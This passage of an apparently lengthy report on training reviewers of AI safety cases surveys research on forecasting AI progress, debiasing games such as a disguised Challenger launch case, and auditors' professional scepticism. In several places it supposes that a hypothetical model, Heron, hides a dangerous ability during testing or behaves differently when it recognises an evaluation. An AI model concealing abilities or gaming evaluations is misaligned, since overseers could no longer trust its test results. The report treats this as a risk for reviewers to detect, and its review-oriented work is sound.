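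In the ten studies, filling in a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect, contrary to what Hu and Simmons had expected. In three of the studies they tried to lower people's confidence, but none of their methods worked. Their explanation is that allocating probabilities strengthens what people already believe. A reviewer who puts 70% on "no serious harm" and divides the rest among several kinds of disaster may then feel that each disaster is unlikely and that the original judgment was right.

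The participants had no training in probability and were predicting sports results and other people's preferences, so experienced reviewers might react differently. The finding also doesn't conflict with the benefit of correcting the British analysts' probabilities, because a set of probabilities can add up to 100% and still put far too much on one answer. Writing down distributions is useful because somebody can score them later, but a trainer shouldn't assume that it makes reviewers more humble.

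### How forecasters have done on AI progress

Safety cases often contain forecasts about AI. Heron's safety case, for example, depends on the claim that nobody will get much more ability out of the model within a year. Forecasters have made many predictions of this kind since 2021, and most of their errors in predicting scores on tests of AI ability have been in the same direction.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the superforecasters were furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low, even after a year of feedback.

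The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
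|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also surprised, but less so. The four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who expects slow progress in general will get all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

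Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Their median forecast may have beaten the first rule but did not beat the second. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. A reviewer could still calculate the trend before considering reasons to depart from it, as the Good Judgment Project's course recommended.

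Forecasters did better on AI in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who expected rapid progress and took AI risk seriously. Their median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% reached), but too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% reached).

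They did worse on some questions that matter for safety. When they made their forecasts, the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 35%. They expected it to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%, a gain about three-quarters larger than they expected. Some had not looked at the trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing such alarming scores. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which it did. One such event doesn't prove they were badly calibrated, but many had doubted models could help non-experts create these threats. A reviewer of Heron's safety case should ask how well the company's forecasting method would have predicted the 2025 Cybench scores.

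Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In April and early May, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did, and they predicted a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts.

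*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. His forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 32% by the end of 2026 was more optimistic than most, but they reached 94% by September. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier that summer, leading forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%.

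Todd's article is partly a collection of striking misses, and some experts whom Alexander consulted don't think forecasting AI is a special problem. An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as computing power. Still, forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in so many contests over five years that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

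The cause may partly be the use of comparison classes, the habit that helped most in the political tournament. Comparison classes are useful when the future resembles the past, but until 2026 AI had never solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The Nimrod's reviewers relied on a clean record in much the same way. Todd thinks he also misread the scale of early progress. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test can reflect as much improvement in the model as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can precede large ones. A course could teach that in a few minutes, but nobody has tested whether it would improve reviewers' forecasts.

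Reviewers could also ask an AI system for a forecast. On ordinary questions about world events, the best systems are now about as good as skilled people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters did better than the ten best AI forecasting programs, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. But Alexander reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. About a year earlier, they were also noticeably worse at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did. A safety case makes a conditional claim about what would happen if the company released the model with certain safeguards.

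### Good forecasters still disagree about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. In its 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than superforecasters did, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate. Once the first 38 answers were known, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

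This could mean that predicting benchmark scores and hydrogen prices has little to do with judging the risk of extinction, or that 38 questions were too few to reveal a connection. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, a better forecasting record gives a decision-maker little reason to prefer one reviewer's estimate of catastrophic risk. The record is more useful for claims that can soon be checked. For example, a reviewer and the company could each predict Heron's hacking scores twelve months after release, and anyone could compare both predictions with the result.

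## One-session debiasing training and a disguised launch decision

The forecasting tournament tested people only on the kind of question they had practised. IARPA, which sponsored it, also paid for video games meant to reduce biases that affect intelligence analysis. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave one of these games to business students in Paris. The students also had to decide, in an ordinary class, whether to race a car whose engine was almost certain to fail, and nobody told them that the game and the race were connected.

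### Games and videos for intelligence analysts

IARPA chose six biases for the programme, called Sirius, and hired companies and universities to build the games. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two games, each covering three of the biases:

- *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* deals with confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation).
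- *Missing: The Final Secret* deals with anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does).

In the first game, players search for a missing neighbour and clear her of a crime, making decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases and give real examples, such as analysts' conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players then learn how biased their own decisions were and do practice problems with immediate feedback.

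In one type of problem, a baker uses margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the cake still turns out well. A player who suspects that the honey made the cake good may want to bake another cake with honey. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, because this could show that the honey made no difference.

Morewedge's team compared each game with a 30-minute video that gave examples and advice about the same three biases but no practice or feedback. They randomly assigned people to play or watch, and 243 people completed the laboratory session in the first experiment and 238 in the second. Participants answered questions designed to reveal the biases, both before the training and straight after it. About four-fifths of them also took a final test online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks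 later in the second.

| Fall in overall bias score | Straight after training | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for about an hour's training, though some faded. For confirmation bias, the bias most relevant to reviewers, the first game's effect size was 1.09 right after training and 0.58 eight weeks later. The improvement also extended to forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught. This is some evidence of transfer, though only from one set of test questions to another.

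People who watched the videos were better than the players at naming and recognising biases immediately after training, but players of the first game gave less biased answers. A trainer who tested reviewers only on definitions would therefore have picked the less effective course.

Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests three times. *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017), an independent evaluation of five games, included a group who watched an unrelated video. That group's bias scores also fell, but by less than the players' did. In the first of the evaluation's two experiments, four of the five games were still more effective after eight weeks than a video about the biases. In the second, none of the three games tested were more effective than the video after twelve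 weeks. The training therefore seems to do more than repeated testing, but the advantage of games over videos may not last.

### The race

Sellier's team wanted to know whether the training would work when nothing reminded people of it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others had doubted that it would, reasoning that people may correct a bias when a test prompts them but not in ordinary life.

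The business school HEC Paris offered its students the first game as free training in managerial decision-making. The students picked a session within a 20-day period and played for 80 to 100 minutes. Separately, a different teacher gave them an unannounced case to solve alone in class. Some students solved the case after playing the game and others before.

The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each student leads a motor racing team and must choose whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large and certain cost, while racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no clear pattern on its own. Another shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. The graphs have different scales, and only a student who compares them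 will see that failure is almost certain in the cold on race day.

Of 318 students on the courses, 316 volunteered for the training. The researchers excluded 26 who might have known the case, which left 290.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 108 | 182 |
| Chose to race | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Average number of arguments for racing | 2.07 | 1.45 |
| Average number of arguments against racing | 1.08 | 1.23 |

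The share of students who made the unsafe choice, to race, was 13.4 percentage points lower among trained students than untrained ones, though most trained students still raced. Trained students' odds of racing were 0.55 times those of untrained students (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.92), so the real effect could be very large or quite small.

The published version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the percentages it reports work out to a relative reduction of 19%. The abstract on the journal society's website also gives 19%.

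Sellier and colleagues did not assign students to the two groups at random, so more careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The effect remained when they adjusted for grades, work experience and scores on a test of how readily people question their first intuition. They also compared only students who had played the game within three days before or after the case, since these students had chosen similar dates. Among these 94 students, 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race. Differences between early and late volunteers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though random assignment would have been more convincing.

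The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. The 125 students who trained up to 11 days before the case raced 56.8% of the time, and the 57 who trained at least 43 days before it raced 63.2% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. But the second group raced only 9 points less often than the untrained students, and that gap could also easily be chance in a group of 57.

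### Better judgment or more caution

All the students received a version of the case in which racing was wrong, so a course that made them more willing to withdraw from any race would have produced the same result as one that helped them recognise a dangerous race.

The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no version in which the cold was harmless. The hit rate, here the share who withdrew, was 27.8% without training and 41.2% with it. If 10% of untrained students and 18% of trained ones had withdrawn from a harmless race, d′ would have been about 0.69 in both groups.

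Sellier and colleagues considered whether the training had only made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for confidence. This is a weak check, because a cautious person can be very confident that withdrawing is right.

The researchers favor the explanation that trained students argued less one-sidedly for what they were already inclined to do. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, which fits this explanation and statistically accounted for much of the training's effect on the decision. But students submitted their reasons along with their decision, and anyone who has decided to withdraw will probably list fewer reasons to race. The researchers acknowledge that students may have come up with their reasons after deciding, to justify the decision.

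Trained students also paid no more attention to temperature, the crucial evidence, than untrained students. That counts against the idea that the training helped them find the danger, but doesn't rule it out, because the measure recorded only whether students mentioned temperature and used it in an argument. A student who misread the graphs could have used temperature to argue for racing.

### How close the race is to a safety review

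The case resembles a reviewer's task. It ends in a decision to go ahead or stop, there is a financial incentive to go ahead, and the reassuring reading of the evidence is the easiest one. People can see the danger only by comparing two documents. Heron's reviewers might likewise have to compare two pieces of evidence to notice that they share a fault.

The test was also more natural than most. The students did not know anyone was measuring their bias, they were deciding about a subject the game had not covered, and some had trained weeks earlier. None of the ACH experiments tested people this way.

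However, the racing case has one right answer, and the two graphs are enough to find it. A reviewer of an AI safety case often has to work out which evidence is missing and ask for it. The game might help with this, since it teaches people to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but the study didn't test that because the students had nobody to ask for more evidence.

The students were also not engine experts, and the case was designed so that they didn't need to be, since comparing two graphs is a general skill. Judging whether a model could hide an ability takes knowledge of language models, which a game about a missing neighbour can't teach. The training could have a smaller effect on experts if they already make such comparisons, or a larger one if they better understand what the comparisons mean.

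The students also had no stake in the outcome. No car would crash, and no employer or client would be angry if they withdrew. The Nimrod's reviewers had little time and little to gain from finding a problem, and the experiment provides no evidence that training would still help under such pressure.

### How often debiasing lasts or transfers

No published study appears to have repeated the racing experiment. In PsyPost's article *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers acknowledged that they had only "a single field experiment" and called for replication in other domains.

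Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested debiasing at least two weeks after training, or on real behaviour in a different setting. Of 52 candidates, 12 qualified. Eleven of these tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. Only one, the racing experiment, measured transfer in the strict sense. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

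This conclusion is fair, but it rests more on a lack of tests than on failed ones. Most of the 12 studies found that some benefit remained after weeks or months. The reviewers also excluded studies that aimed to improve reasoning in general without targeting named biases.

They were also sceptical of the racing result, partly because they misread it. They wrote that the training had transferred for about 19% of the students, and called this low. But 19% is the relative fall in the share of students who raced. Assuming the training led no one to race who would otherwise have withdrawn, it changed the decisions of about 13% of all students. That share is even smaller, but a safety organisation might still be glad of it for under two hours of training.

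Korteling and colleagues make a better criticism when they suggest that the students may have learned a "trick" of looking for evidence against whatever hypothesis they are testing. The trick might not change how confirmation bias affects what people remember and how they interpret what they read. Still, a safety case states its main claim on the first page, so a reviewer who reliably looked for evidence against that claim would have gained something useful, even if the rest of their thinking stayed just as biased.

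A larger review suggests that such training usually has modest effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that the reviewers could combine, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and the reviewers were unsure whether the benefits carried over to real decisions.

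### Professional risk analysts

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up with working professionals. The researchers trained people who assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government, at a conference attended by more than half of that country's national risk analysts. The training took about 40 minutes and was a lecture on biases followed by the racing case, this time as a group exercise. The researchers analysed complete answers from 56 analysts and 116 master's students.

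The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before the training, even on questions outside their field. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so experience had not made the training redundant. After the training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The study had no untrained group, retested people straight after the training, and used puzzles about how to test a hypothesis, so it can't show whether the analysts' estimates of real risks became more accurate. Three of its authors had also worked on the earlier experiments with the game.

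Most analysts and students thought they were less biased than other people, but this belief was unrelated to how biased their answers were. On this evidence, an organisation can't identify its least biased reviewers by asking them.

### A semester of practice

Longer training has produced larger and more lasting effects, though on different biases. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking class first got students to accept a simple rule in an easy case, such as not concluding from one coincidence that chocolate causes acne. For the rest of the semester, they practised spotting where the rule applied in harder cases on unrelated subjects.

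Students rated seven arguments by how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). Two of the arguments were reasonably sound, which provided a check that the racing experiment lacked.

| Average rating | Trained: before | Trained: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
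| Flawed: ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Flawed: counts money already spent as a reason to continue | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 |
| Flawed: ignores better alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 |
| Sound: argues for a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Sound: argues for a course of action | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

The trained students became much harsher on the flawed arguments and hardly any harsher on the sound ones, so they had learned to discriminate between them. (A fifth flawed argument, about runs of luck, showed no clear effect, probably because most students rejected it from the start.)

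Sixteen months later, the trained students still did better on new examples of the same four errors. Some of the benefit had faded. Their rating of the argument from correlation had risen to 3.39, still below the other students' 4.98. They also rated the sound arguments somewhat lower than the others, which Bishop and colleagues say could be excessive scepticism or healthy humility.

Only 28 trained students took the last test, and they may have been those who remembered the class best. Students also chose their own classes, and each test had only one question per error. The new examples used the same format as the earlier tests, and one of the researchers had taught the class. These students knew that they were evaluating arguments, whereas the students in Paris had to notice that something was wrong.

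## Financial auditors trained to doubt their clients

Unlike the students in Paris who withdrew from the race, financial auditors have a client they might offend. A company's managers write its accounts, and the company pays an outside firm to check them. Reviewers of AI safety cases also judge claims by an organisation that wants them accepted and controls much of the evidence. Accounting researchers have tested several ways of making auditors more critical, often on working professionals. They have also studied what happens to the careers of auditors who act on their doubts.

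### Scepticism as a duty

Auditors aim to give reasonable assurance that a client's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to people who rely on those accounts. Auditing standards require professional scepticism, usually described as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. Regulators often blame poor audits on a lack of scepticism. But Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, report that there is no clear consensus on what professional scepticism is or how to measure it.

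Some international audit firms give junior staff a questionnaire that measures how sceptical they are, tell them the result, and urge the low scorers to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey describe this training practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. An auditor could comply by distrusting everything, which would catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms.

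An auditor's position discourages doubt about the client. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a paper on outside checks of how responsibly suppliers behave, cites evidence that such audits are often too lenient, particularly if the auditor feels beholden to the supplier. QinetiQ's lax sign-off of the Nimrod safety case may have had a similar cause.

### Brainstorming about fraud

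An American auditing standard, SAS 99, made audit teams hold a brainstorming session about fraud in every audit. Beasley and Jenkins explain in the *Journal of Accountancy* that the session is meant to make the team consider where fraud might be and to remind everyone to stay sceptical. Key members take part, from the lead partner down to new staff. The practice continues, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Assessing and Responding to Fraud Risk* (2024) calls for active participation from people at all levels of experience. Unlike a premortem, the session does not require anyone to assume that the worst has already happened.

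*Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) compared the ideas auditors had on their own with those their teams produced together. The teams had fewer ideas overall but more good ones. This is encouraging for reviewers, since the students who learned STRIDE produced long lists in which half or more of the threats were false.

The auditors also rated the risk of fraud higher after brainstorming, and the increase was greater where fraud was present, which suggests they got somewhat better at distinguishing fraudulent companies from honest ones. But Carpenter does not say that ratings rose only for fraudulent companies, so the auditors may have become more suspicious of honest ones too. Suppose the average rating went from 40 to 70 for fraudulent companies and from 40 to 50 for honest ones. The auditors would be better at telling the two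 apart, but a firm that investigated every company rated 45 or more would also investigate many more honest clients.

Real brainstorming sessions vary a lot. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* (Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins, 2010) surveyed auditors about the sessions in 179 audits. It found some evidence that auditors' risk ratings followed the warning signs more closely after better sessions. According to North Carolina State University's summary of the study (NC State, 2010), teams with good sessions also used techniques such as surprise stock checks when the risk of fraud was high.

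These are auditors' own reports, and a capable team might hold a good session and choose good tests without the session improving the tests. Landis, Jerris and Braswell report that in 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, complained that some teams held their brainstorming sessions late, skipped them or left out key people. A reviewing organisation that made brainstorming compulsory could expect some of its staff to do the same.

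### From noticing a risk to choosing a test

Auditors who recognise a high risk of fraud often carry out their standard tests anyway. Hoffman and Zimbelman published an experiment on this problem in 2009 and summarised it in *How Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Can Help Auditors Detect Fraud* (2012). They gave audit managers a case with a high risk of fraud and asked them how they would change the standard audit plan. Some managers first reasoned strategically, by considering how the client might be hiding a fraud. Some brainstormed in groups, some did both and some did neither. A panel of fraud experts had already worked out which changes would be effective.

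For example, an auditor who counts the stock in a company's main warehouse every December might realise that the managers could move goods there for the day. Counting more carefully wouldn't reveal this, but an unannounced visit to another warehouse might.

Strategic reasoning and brainstorming each led to better plans. Combining them brought no significant gain, so a manager who reasoned strategically while working alone did about as well as a group. If this holds for reviewers of safety cases, a small organisation could get much of the benefit without assembling a team. However, the experiment measured the work auditors planned, not the fraud they found. Every manager also had a high-risk case, so the experiment can't show whether strategic reasoning would make auditors plan expensive extra tests for honest clients.

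Mock, Srivastava and Wright (2017) varied the risk, which the racing experiment did not do, by giving 76 experienced auditors cases in which specific fraud risks were either present or absent. Some auditors used a formal model that made them assess each cause of fraud separately, such as the pressure on managers and their opportunity to cheat. These auditors rated the high-risk cases as high and the low-risk cases as low, while auditors using the traditional approach rated both about the same. The auditors who used the model were therefore better at telling high risk from low, but they did not choose more effective tests.

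Popova (2018) found almost the reverse. Auditors who considered error and fraud as two separate risks were no more sensitive to the level of risk than auditors who used the older categories. But they adapted their plans better when the risk of fraud was high, adding more new tests and assigning more experienced staff. Rating a risk and deciding what to do about it seem to be partly separate skills, so a trainer who measured only the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion from either experiment.

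Auditors can also test more without testing better. In 2003, Glover, Prawitt and colleagues found that after an earlier fraud standard, auditors were more likely to expand their testing when the risk rose, but they still did not change the kind of test. Checking more invoices may not expose a client who forges them, because the client can forge as many as the auditor asks to see.

Clients can also adapt. According to the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, managers in one experiment committed less fraud when they learned that auditors would think strategically about them, but the fraud that remained was harder to detect.

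### Finding the right explanation

Auditors often compare a figure in the accounts with what other information would lead them to expect. If sales have risen while the number of customers has fallen, the company may have raised its prices, won one very large order or invented some of the sales. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* (2015), Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman taught auditors who find such a mismatch to generate many possible explanations (divergent thinking) and then eliminate the ones that don't fit the facts (convergent thinking).

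Auditors who learned both steps generated better explanations than auditors who learned only the first, and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it. Both groups had practised generating explanations, so the extra benefit came from adding the second step. Most of the security exercises and premortems described earlier taught only something like the first step.

A reviewer could treat Heron's 200 failed attacks in the same way. The model might lack the ability, it might be hiding it, or a fault in the simulation might have made the attacks impossible. If a human expert can complete the two hard stages in the same simulation, the reviewer can rule out such a fault. The next test then has to determine whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

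The method resembles ACH but doesn't require the analyst to add up crude scores. It also starts from something that already looks odd, so an auditor who never notices that customer numbers have fallen has nothing to explain.

### Prompting auditors to deliberate

Some of the hardest figures to audit are estimates, such as the value of a business that nobody has offered to buy. The managers' estimate may rest on forecasts of sales, costs and interest rates many years ahead, much as Heron's safety case rests on a forecast of the model's progress. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about auditing such estimates for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015). The auditors tended to verify the managers' numbers one by one instead of asking whether the whole estimate made sense. A safety case reviewer can make the same mistake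 by checking every citation without asking whether the whole argument makes sense.

In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tried to change this with a prompt that put auditors in a deliberative mindset. Psychologists say people are in a deliberative mindset while they are still weighing whether to do something, and in an implemental mindset once they have decided and are working out how to do it.

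The prompted auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates, and finding errors is the outcome that matters most. They made more use of contradictory information from other parts of the audit, and further analysis suggested that they were thinking differently and not just working harder. Greater suspicion alone would not obviously have that effect, so this is better evidence of improved judgment than a higher rejection rate would be. The result does not show how long a prompt's effect lasts, and reviewing a safety case can take months.

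*A study of auditors' professional skepticism*, a later thesis from City University of Hong Kong, gives partial support. It found that people in a deliberative mindset were more likely to correctly answer questions about information they had come across incidentally. Other results were less clear.

*An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks*, a dissertation from the University of Alabama, tested sceptical judgment (recognising a problem) separately from sceptical action (doing something about it). The deliberative mindset helped with judgment and the implemental one with action. A reviewer in a deliberative mindset might therefore spot a weak claim but keep weighing it when they should be asking the developer for more tests. One dissertation can't settle this, but the finding is consistent with the gap between risk ratings and chosen tests in the fraud experiments.

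### When a justified doubt finds nothing

An auditor who follows up a suspicious figure spends time, may go over budget and may annoy the client, and the figure often has an innocent explanation. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* that supervisors rewarded staff whose appropriate doubts uncovered a misstatement but marked down staff whose equally appropriate doubts did not. This is an outcome effect, in which people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known.

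According to a summary by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the penalty remained even when the junior auditor had consulted the supervisor before doing the extra work. Junior staff expect the penalty, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

Penalizing auditors for investigations that find nothing could undo even very good training, because most suspicious figures turn out to be correct. Suppose an auditor comes across 100 suspicious figures, 5 of which conceal a misstatement. After a very good course, the auditor investigates 4 of those 5 and only 19 of the other 95. This is excellent work, but the supervisor disapproves of the 19 investigations that found nothing, which are more than four-fifths of the total. A colleague who ignores all 100 figures stays on budget and will probably never hear about the 5 misstatements. Forecasters can learn from their scores to forecast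 better, but auditors learn from this kind of feedback to stop investigating.

The numbers above are invented, but serious misstatements do seem to be rare. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. Of the auditors in their own experiment, 26% had never found a material misstatement. They point out that firms routinely teach scepticism with cases that do contain misstatements. Trainees therefore see doubt uncover misstatements, but at work they find that it usually doesn't.

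### Rewarding doubt

An obvious remedy is to reward auditors for justified doubts whether or not they find a problem. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this by giving an imaginary audit to 112 auditors with an average of just under three years' experience. Each auditor read that they had questioned the client's assumptions about how long its equipment would last. The extra work had found nothing, caused friction with the client and gone over budget. In the evaluation, the manager told half of the auditors that they had "exceeded expectations" and the other half that they had only met them.

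The auditors then examined the client's sales, which had risen by 9%. Measures such as the number of customers and employees had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version of the case. Among auditors without the reward, 35% wanted more audit work when the fall was smallest and 70% when it was largest. The size of the fall made little difference to auditors with the reward, and only 44% of them wanted more work when it was largest. They had noticed that the figures conflicted but were less willing than the others to tell their manager.

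The researchers think auditors saw the reward as luck and decided to quit while they were ahead. If so, the reward made them less discriminating, since those who received it no longer responded differently to minor and severe warning signs.

The evidence is weaker than the explanation suggests. Only about 18 auditors saw each version, so the gap between 70% and 44% is about five people and could be due to chance. Across all versions, auditors with and without the reward asked for more work about equally often. The harmful effect appeared in a statistical model that separated the auditors' sense of personal benefit from other influences. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) makes the stronger claim that the reward made auditors less likely to act on red flags.

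The same announcement describes two more experiments from the published version. In one, 36 professional auditors again responded badly to a reward, but 52 accounting graduate students became more likely to follow up red flags. The researchers infer that auditors learn their caution at work, though students and professionals differ in other ways. In the other experiment, 71 accounting students worked on the same case, and those who read that their supervisor consistently supported justified doubts identified and investigated more red flags. Consistent support therefore looks more promising than a single reward, but this test used students, who had not yet learned to expect the penalty.

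### Trying to remove the penalty

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) tested whether supervisors mark staff down because they see only that the work went over budget. They had the budget file state that justified scepticism had caused the overrun. This explanation did not reduce the penalty, which appeared again in all three studies.

Asking supervisors to imagine the junior auditor's position worked better. In *A matter of perspective* (2023), Brown and Millar prompted some supervisors to do this before writing an evaluation. The supervisors thought about the junior auditor's experience and difficulties and jotted down a few notes, according to Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*. They were then equally likely to rate appropriate scepticism "above expectations" whether or not it uncovered a misstatement. The prompt takes little effort and is easy to copy, but fairer evaluations will help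 only if junior staff come to expect them.

Some supervisors reward justified doubts without prompting. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey of 127 supervisors, which found that those who did this tended to suspend judgment, had received such rewards themselves, or had worked where staff consulted one another freely. The researchers examined 19 possible factors, so one of these three could easily be a coincidence. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that the behaviour of senior staff spreads to their juniors.

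Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty exists. In *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with practising auditors that separated the effects of the decision to investigate, the result and going over budget. Like Brazel's teams, they found that auditors who uncovered a misstatement received higher evaluations than those who did not. But they concluded that supervisors were giving extra credit for finding a misstatement rather than penalising auditors who found none, and that going over budget did not lower evaluations either.

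The distinction matters for training because, if Marshall's team is right, the workplace only fails to encourage what the course taught. An auditor who investigates and finds nothing does no worse than one who never looked. Brazel's teams have replicated their result several times, but the replications share authors and don't resolve how to interpret the gap. Even a bonus can discourage doubt in firms that rank staff against each other, as many audit firms do, because one person's bonus lowers the rank of everyone without one.

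### What carries over to AI safety cases

The auditors' methods transfer to safety case review more easily than their results do. A reviewer of Heron's safety case could reason strategically about both the company and the model. The company might choose its evidence knowing which tests reviewers usually ask for, and the model might behave differently if it recognised those tests. The second possibility has no exact counterpart in accounting, because accounts don't react to being audited.

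The auditors' results depended on knowledge that AI reviewers mostly lack. Accounting standards specify when a company may record a sale, so an auditor who finds one recorded too early can cite the rule. There is no comparable rule for how much evidence establishes that a model is not hiding an ability. Hoffman and Zimbelman could also ask fraud experts which tests would work because those experts had seen many frauds, whereas nobody has seen many AI models conceal a dangerous ability and then cause a disaster.

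Auditors also review the same kinds of account every year and can compare them with the previous year's. AI reviewers have only a few published safety cases to learn from, and each may concern a new model and use a new argument. They will probably benefit more from learning how to examine an unfamiliar claim than from learning to recognise familiar patterns.

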